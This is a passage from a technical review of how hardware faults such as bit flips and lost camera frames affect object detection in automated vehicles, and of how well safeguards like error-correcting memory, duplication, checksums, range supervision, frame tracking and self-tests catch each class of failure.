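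The same class of error affected the risk of collision very differently depending on which car it concerned. When Nascimento and colleagues hid or invented the first car in the row, the odds of a collision were 6.1 times as high as without errors. For the third car, they were 0.24 times as high, so the error made a collision less likely. The cars' speeds and starting positions probably explain the difference, and another junction could reverse the pattern. Counting missed and false objects would not distinguish between these errors.

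Duration also mattered. Delaying all information by 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. This is the experiment's closest match to a late track caused by low confidence, although a confidence drop normally delays the track of one object, not all information. The result supports setting a time limit in the requirement, but the right limit depends on the scene.

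The collision odds probably understate the harm of a lasting error. In half of the tests, the simulator decided once, at the start of the run, whether the error would occur, with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50%. If the five settings were equally common, more than four fifths of these runs had no error. The odds of a collision in this half were still 3.9 times as high as without errors, compared with 2.3 times in the half where errors came and went.

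The distance results are harder to trust. The average closest distance to another car fell from 8.6 metres to about 7 metres, and the drop was almost the same at an error probability of 1% as at 10%. At 1%, nearly all the runs with a single draw at the start had no added errors, so something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results don't have this problem, because error probabilities of 1% and 5% did not significantly change the odds of a collision.

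### Do failures per image predict danger?

A failure rate per image doesn't account for the manoeuvre the vehicle is performing. *FaultGene* reports reference tests of a driving system on an embedded computer in which losing 10% of camera frames reduced the share of successful overtaking manoeuvres to 55%. When the car was only following another vehicle, 94% of runs still succeeded. The system processed only 10 camera images per second, so each lost frame left a longer gap between images than it would have at 40 per second.

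In the same tests, bit flips in the perception software generally reduced success in completing manoeuvres less than flips in planning or control, because later modules can correct some perception errors. But success in these tests is different from safety, since a car that stops for an object that isn't there may fail its task without hurting anyone. The tests also provide little information about pedestrians.

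Some experiments are designed to find the worst case. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) describes a search for the weight bits and moments at which a flip does the most damage to OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The tests use 60-second simulated drives and record collisions and lane departures. Such a search can reveal a dangerous combination of bit and moment that random sampling would miss, but it cannot show how often random faults cause accidents.

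Experimenters can also weight each failure by how much the object matters to the vehicle. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, propose weights based on three quantities: how far away the object is, how close it will come to the vehicle if both keep their present speed and direction, and how long that will take. If p is the object's position relative to the vehicle and v its relative velocity, the time and distance of the closest approach are

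t = −(p · v) / |v|²

r = |p + v t|

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second and two pedestrians stand next to each other, 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. One starts walking left towards the car's path and the other walks right, both at 1.5 metres per second. The pedestrian walking left will meet the car in 2 seconds, while the one walking right will come no closer than about 5.9 metres. Missing either pedestrian counts as one missed object in one image, but only the one walking left is about to be hit.

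Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, and their ranking differed from the usual one in several settings. A detector with a better average score is therefore not always better at finding the objects that matter. Ceccarelli and Montecchi treat missed objects as a safety problem and false objects as a reliability problem, reasoning that a false object may interrupt the journey needlessly. This understates the risk of false objects on a motorway, where an unnecessary stop can cause a crash.

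The weights also assume constant speed and direction, so a child standing still at the kerb gets a low weight until the child runs into the road. Engineers can allow for this by giving all pedestrians near the road a minimum weight.

The rate of failures per image is useful for finding weak parts of a chip and for comparing two versions of it under the same conditions. But it is a poor estimate of danger, because a fault that hides an approaching pedestrian for one second adds few failures to the count, while harmless false detections in the sky can add many. To test the example requirements, experimenters would need to run each fault on driving videos and record the size, distance and path of every lost or false object, and how many frames each error lasts.

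## Which safeguards catch which failures

Engineers can check for hardware faults at several points, from the stored bits to the vehicle's driving commands. Checking the bits or the arithmetic catches errors early, including many harmless ones. A check on the driving commands doesn't flag most harmless errors, but it leaves less time to react and misses most changes in the detector's confidence.

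### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores check bits with each block of data, commonly 8 for every 64 bits of data. When the chip reads the block, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If a single bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches shows which one, and the chip flips it back.

ECC prevents all three failure classes when the cause is a single flipped bit in protected memory, because it restores the weight before the detector uses it. But as Syed and colleagues point out, the multiply-and-add units in accelerators have no ECC. If one of them produces a wrong result, the memory stores that result with matching check bits, so ECC finds no error when the result is read later.

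How much ECC helps a detector is uncertain. Rech says it reduces silent errors about tenfold, but in neutron-beam tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, it reduced Faster R-CNN's by only 13.6%. Critical errors did not fall as much as tolerable ones.

### Running the calculation twice

A chip can also check its calculations using lockstep, in which two identical processor cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. According to *PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), this takes more than twice the area and power of a single core, so manufacturers use it mainly in small processors. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which core is right. Adding a third core allows a majority vote, but takes roughly three times the area and power of a single core.

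Duplication misses an error when both copies produce the same wrong result. This happens if they read the same corrupted weight from shared memory or send identical inputs through the same defective multiplier. Suvizi and Venkataramani describe automotive designs in which one core runs slightly behind the other, so a disturbance that hits both at once affects them at different steps of the computation.

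PEEK uses small checker cores to repeat segments of the main core's program shortly after they run, which takes less hardware than full duplication. Earlier designs like this did not check operating-system code, so many test programs fell short of the fault coverage required for ASIL B or C. PEEK checks that code too, slows the main core by about 2% and detects errors within microseconds. Its additions enlarge the main core by 1.8% and the checker cores by 3.8%, and the checker cores themselves take up further chip area. PEEK could protect a processor that runs the tracker and planner, but not the GPU or accelerator that usually runs the detector.

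### Exact and tolerant comparison

An exact comparison raises an alarm if even one bit differs, whether a fault lowers the pedestrian's score from 0.62 to 0.6199 or deletes the detection entirely. It therefore catches every case of incorrect confidence, along with many changes too small to matter. After each alarm, the vehicle must repeat the calculation or switch to a backup system. Jha, Cui and colleagues argue in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* that many such alarms make the vehicle less available without making it safer.

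Exact comparison also requires two fault-free copies to produce identical outputs. Jha and colleagues ran two copies of a driving system on separate processors with the same input, and the outputs differed slightly even without a fault. They had to allow for small differences, which meant setting a limit on how large a difference was acceptable.

Like the confidence criteria in experiments, any such limit can miss a small change that crosses a threshold and flag a large one that does not. A limit that is too strict can also stop a moving car unnecessarily. Comparing the final lists of objects without their scores would solve both problems, but it would miss a drop in confidence from 0.62 to 0.51, which may stop the tracker from starting a track.

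### Checking only part of the work

Duplicating only the most vulnerable layers adds less overhead than duplicating the whole network. *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor* identifies these layers by estimating how likely a fault in each one is to affect the output. In results reported in 2018, selective duplication detected over 90% of errors in YOLO with less than 60% overhead. The detection rate doesn't show whether the undetected errors were small changes in confidence scores or missed pedestrians. Comparing the outputs of duplicated layers exactly catches all confidence changes that arise in those layers, but no others.

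Checksums can replace duplication for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's work. Suppose the chip multiplies a table of weights by a table of inputs:

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of the weight table add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by the inputs gives 62 and 72, which must equal the column sums of the result. If a fault changes the 43 to 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, which reveals the error. The check also catches a corrupted weight if the software computed the weight sums beforehand.

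*ALBERTA* (2023) applies checksums to transformers. For DeiT-base, an image classifier, duplicating selected layers covered 90% of the vulnerability but added about 40% more computation. Checksums covered 99% and added about 0.2%, and the total added computation stayed below 2% even when flagged calculations were repeated. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, so this check also needs a tolerance, and it can miss errors smaller than that tolerance. Results from a classifier don't show how far such an error could move a detector's scores.

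### Activation range supervision

Range supervision looks for implausible values inside the network. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, engineers run the healthy network on many images and record the lowest and highest values in each layer.
2. They insert a check after selected layers, usually the activation and pooling layers.
3. On the road, the check compares every value with the recorded limits.
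4. If a value is outside them, the check either clamps it to the nearest limit or sets it to zero.

Suppose range supervision has an upper limit of 20 and a value should be 3. If a flipped exponent bit turns it into 10³⁸, clamping reduces it to 20 and zeroing sets it to 0. The remaining error is 17 or 3, which is often small enough for later layers to absorb. If a milder fault turns the 3 into 12, the value is within the limits and passes unchanged. Range supervision therefore removes the huge values that cause most ghosts but misses moderate errors. Both these moderate errors and the errors left by clamping or zeroing can shift confidence scores.

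Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared both methods on three image classifiers, using limits taken from 143,000 images. The table shows how often one flipped sign or exponent bit in a weight changed a correct classification to a wrong one.

| Classifier | No safeguard | Clamping | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
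| ResNet-50 | 8.7% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 11.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet | 10.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% |

Clamping probably does worse than zeroing here because a wrong weight can push a whole channel over the limit. Clamping then leaves the channel full of maximum values, as if the feature it detects were everywhere in the image. For faults in single intermediate values, clamping worked nearly as well as zeroing.

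### The published safety case

Geissler and colleagues used these experiments to build a prototype safety case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to evidence. The main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe despite soft errors. To support it, they argue that range supervision detects critical errors, corrects them and does not make the remaining ones more severe. They express the risk as a sum over all fault types:

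risk = Σ P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))] × severity

If the system detects 99% of failures and mitigates 98%, the bracket equals 0.03. The formula is conservative because it counts twice any failure that escapes both steps.

They report that about 99% or more of the faults that changed the class also pushed some value outside its limits, and so were detected. This figure does not cover incorrect confidence, because a fault that lowered the score without changing the class did not count as an error. False alarms were rare for weight faults, but for faults in VGG-16's intermediate values, about 18% of the alarms came from faults that left the class correct.

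The severity test used a classifier for traffic-camera images with 11 classes. A mistake counted as critical if it made an object look less vulnerable, for example if a pedestrian became a car or background. One fault in an intermediate value changed the class in 2.8% of cases and caused a critical mistake in 2.2%. These faults most often shifted the output towards "background", which is the closest a classifier comes to missing an object. Zeroing reduced both rates to 0.1% or less.

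This is solid evidence for bit flips in the memory of a classifier, but a carmaker could not reuse it unchanged for a detector. The argument depends on a number format with eight exponent bits and a backup for runs that end in invalid numbers. It also relies on the premise that mistaking a car for a pedestrian is harmless because the vehicle would become more cautious. On a motorway, that caution could cause needless hard braking.

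### Range supervision for transformer detectors

The usual checks do not protect transformers well because they monitor activation layers, while an error in an attention block can spread through the block's linear layers. In 2024, Syed and colleagues introduced Global Clipper, which also limits values in these linear layers. It sets out-of-range values, infinities and NaNs to zero. In their example image, it removed all the ghost objects that a single bit flip had created in DINO-DETR.

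Global Clipper reduced faulty detections in DINO-DETR to nearly 0% for faults in intermediate values and to at most about 3% for weight faults, although only the near-zero figure appears in the abstract. Global Clipper worked less well on Lite-DETR, so Syed and colleagues combined zeroing in the activation layers with clamping in the linear layers. This lowered the rate of faulty detections from 4.5% to 0.5% for faults in intermediate values. Protecting two of the four linear layers in each attention block worked about as well as protecting all four. The researchers call the overhead minimal but give no running times.

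Their metric, like that of Qutub and colleagues, does not count changes that affect only confidence. Replacing a NaN with zero also removes a useful warning sign, unless the software records the replacement.

Zeroing a faulty channel can remove ghosts but make the detector miss a real object. Suppose a wrong weight fills one channel with huge values and the detector reports ghosts all over the image. Zeroing the channel removes them, but if that channel normally contributes 0.6 to a pedestrian's raw value of 0.49, the raw value falls to −0.11 and the score to 0.47, so the pedestrian disappears too. This example is a calculation, and the experiments do not show how often this happens because they count false and missed objects together. It must be rare for faults in DINO-DETR's intermediate values, since almost no faulty images remained. It could be more common for weight faults, where 3%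 remained.

### Recovering objects from earlier frames

*ERODE* (Valpreda, Palumbo and colleagues, 2023) corrects the detector's list of objects by comparing it with earlier frames. A tracker matches new boxes to known objects, and a register stores each object's class and box. The system leaves out any object that appears in only one frame, which removes brief false detections. If a known object disappears, a motion estimator works out its new position from the images, and the system keeps reporting it. The system also treats a sudden change of class or speed as a sign of an error.

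Valpreda and colleagues tested ERODE with the detector EfficientDet D0 on street videos. They flipped bits in up to 0.005% of the intermediate values, in as many as every second frame. When they flipped bits in 0.003% of the values in every second frame, precision fell by 40% without ERODE. Precision and recall both fell much less with ERODE, though they show this only in graphs. Motion estimation needed at most about 15,000 additions per image, which is negligible next to the detector's 2.5 billion multiply-and-add operations.

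The tests always left at least one fault-free frame between faulty ones, and ERODE depends on such frames. A stuck bit that produces the same ghost in every frame would get past the filter. A pedestrian who stays undetected drops out of the register after 10 frames (0.25 seconds at 40 frames per second), and one the detector never found is never added. The filter also delays reporting real objects when they first appear. ERODE cannot correct a changed confidence score because the register does not store scores.

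### Comparing driving commands

DiverseAV, proposed by Jha and colleagues, runs two copies of the driving software, one on the odd camera frames and the other on the even ones. A detector compares their steering, throttle and brake commands over a short window. Two successive frames show nearly the same scene, so fault-free copies give similar commands. But in real driving data, a typical pixel changed in 8 of its 24 bits from one frame to the next, so a permanent fault tends to affect the two copies differently, even when they share a processor.

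Jha and colleagues injected faults into a camera-based driving system in a simulator. They counted a fault as hazardous if it caused an accident or moved the car at least 2 metres off its normal path. Precision is the share of alarms raised by hazardous faults, and recall is the share of hazardous faults that raised an alarm.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.87 |
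| Two full copies on separate processors | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| One copy, compared with its own previous command | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The two full copies raised many more alarms about harmless faults than DiverseAV, which raised none in runs without faults. DiverseAV needed twice the memory of a single copy but hardly any more computing power, because each of its copies processed only half the frames.

Jha and colleagues estimate the probability that a fault is both hazardous and undetected at about 0.001, which is low mainly because few faults were hazardous. Only 37 of the 3,039 runs with GPU faults led to an accident or a large deviation, so the recall of 0.87 is based on few cases. They also assumed that ECC protects the main memory and did not inject faults there.

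DiverseAV responds to a detector failure only if the failure changes the driving commands. The two copies' commands clearly differ if one brakes for a pedestrian and the other does not, but if one copy merely detects the pedestrian with lower confidence, the commands may not differ until that copy brakes late.

### Self-tests for permanent faults

A self-test gives the chip a calculation with a known answer and checks for an exact match, so harmless differences between copies can't cause false alarms. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) develops such tests for NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator design. A standard tool first finds input values that would expose each possible defect in an arithmetic unit. Software then turns these values into the weights and inputs of thousands of tiny neural networks, which the accelerator can run without extra hardware. To test the control logic,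 the accelerator runs layers of the detector itself with specially chosen numbers.

In simulation, the tests detected over 99.9% of stuck-at faults and over 99.0% of transition faults, in which a signal switches too slowly. Random test programs detected less than 80%. With YOLOv3 installed, the full test took about 10.8 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the control logic.

That would fit between two frames, but Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs* that loading thousands of test networks takes too long during normal operation. The tests for the arithmetic units can also need up to 600 megabytes of storage. They conclude that a vehicle could run the tests only at start-up or after a reset, so a defect that appears during a drive could corrupt detections until the next start.

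Their alternative runs a few test images between normal ones, using the weights already in memory, and compares the first layer's output with a stored copy. Six images for one classifier and eight for another exposed about 95% of stuck-at faults in a GPU's multipliers. They took about 0.35 milliseconds to run and needed less than 1 megabyte. The same number of ordinary photographs exposed about 85%. The method covers only multipliers so far, and the team simulated an open-source multiplier, not Nvidia's own.

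Self-tests can reveal a hardware defect before it causes any of the three classes of failure. They do not check detections, so they cannot distinguish the classes. They also miss particle strikes, whose effects on a calculation are gone by the next test, and can miss defects that produce a wrong result only once in millions of calculations.

### Repair during operation

Suvizi and Venkataramani combine fault detection with repair in Auto-Healer. Two copies of a network run on a reconfigurable chip, which compares their results after every multiply-and-add step. If the results differ, both copies repeat the step from the last saved state. If the results then match, the system treats the fault as transient and continues. If they still differ, it treats the fault as permanent and switches to two spare copies.

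Detection and repair took 40 nanoseconds for transient faults and 120 for permanent ones, compared with 0.95 milliseconds for the whole network. Because the comparison is exact, it should also catch errors that would change only the confidence. However, the test network was LeNet-5, a very small classifier, working on 32-by-32-pixel images. The complete system used less than 2% of the chip's logic cells, but more than five times as many as the network alone, and a modern detector is much larger than LeNet-5. Suvizi and Venkataramani report successful recovery in every scenario but don't state how many faults they injected. They also describe repairing stuck memory bits by writing the correct data back, which would not help if the cell is physically stuck.

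### Safeguards by failure class

The table shows what each safeguard can do against each failure class. "Not measured" means that none of the studies above measured the safeguard's effect on that class in an object detector. No study measured how well a safeguard catches incorrect confidence, so the entries in that column follow from how each method works.

| Safeguard | Incorrect confidence | Wrong detection | No prediction | Cost |
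|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | prevents single memory flips; not measured | critical errors fall less than tolerable ones; counted together with missed objects | same combined result | extra memory bits, more program stops |
| Full duplication, exact comparison | flags every difference between copies; not measured | same; not measured | same; not measured | about double |
| Selective layer duplication (YOLO) | flags changes that arise in duplicated layers; not measured separately | over 90% of errors overall; not measured separately | same overall result | under 60% |
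| Checksums | misses errors within the tolerance; not measured | not measured | not measured | about 0.2% more computation (classifier) |
| Range supervision (DINO-DETR) | misses errors within the limits; not measured | faulty detections fall to between 0 and 3%, counted together with missed objects | same combined result; may turn ghosts into misses | described as minimal, no running time |
| ERODE | does not check scores; not measured | removes brief ghosts, so precision falls less | restores known objects for up to 10 frames, so recall falls less | negligible computation |
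| DiverseAV | only if driving commands change; not measured | only if driving commands change; not measured | only if driving commands change; not measured | double the memory |
| Self-test | finds permanent defects only; not measured | same; not measured | same; not measured | 0.35 to 10.8 milliseconds per test |
| Auto-Healer | flags every difference between copies; not measured | same; not measured | same; not measured | over five times the logic cells (small classifier) |
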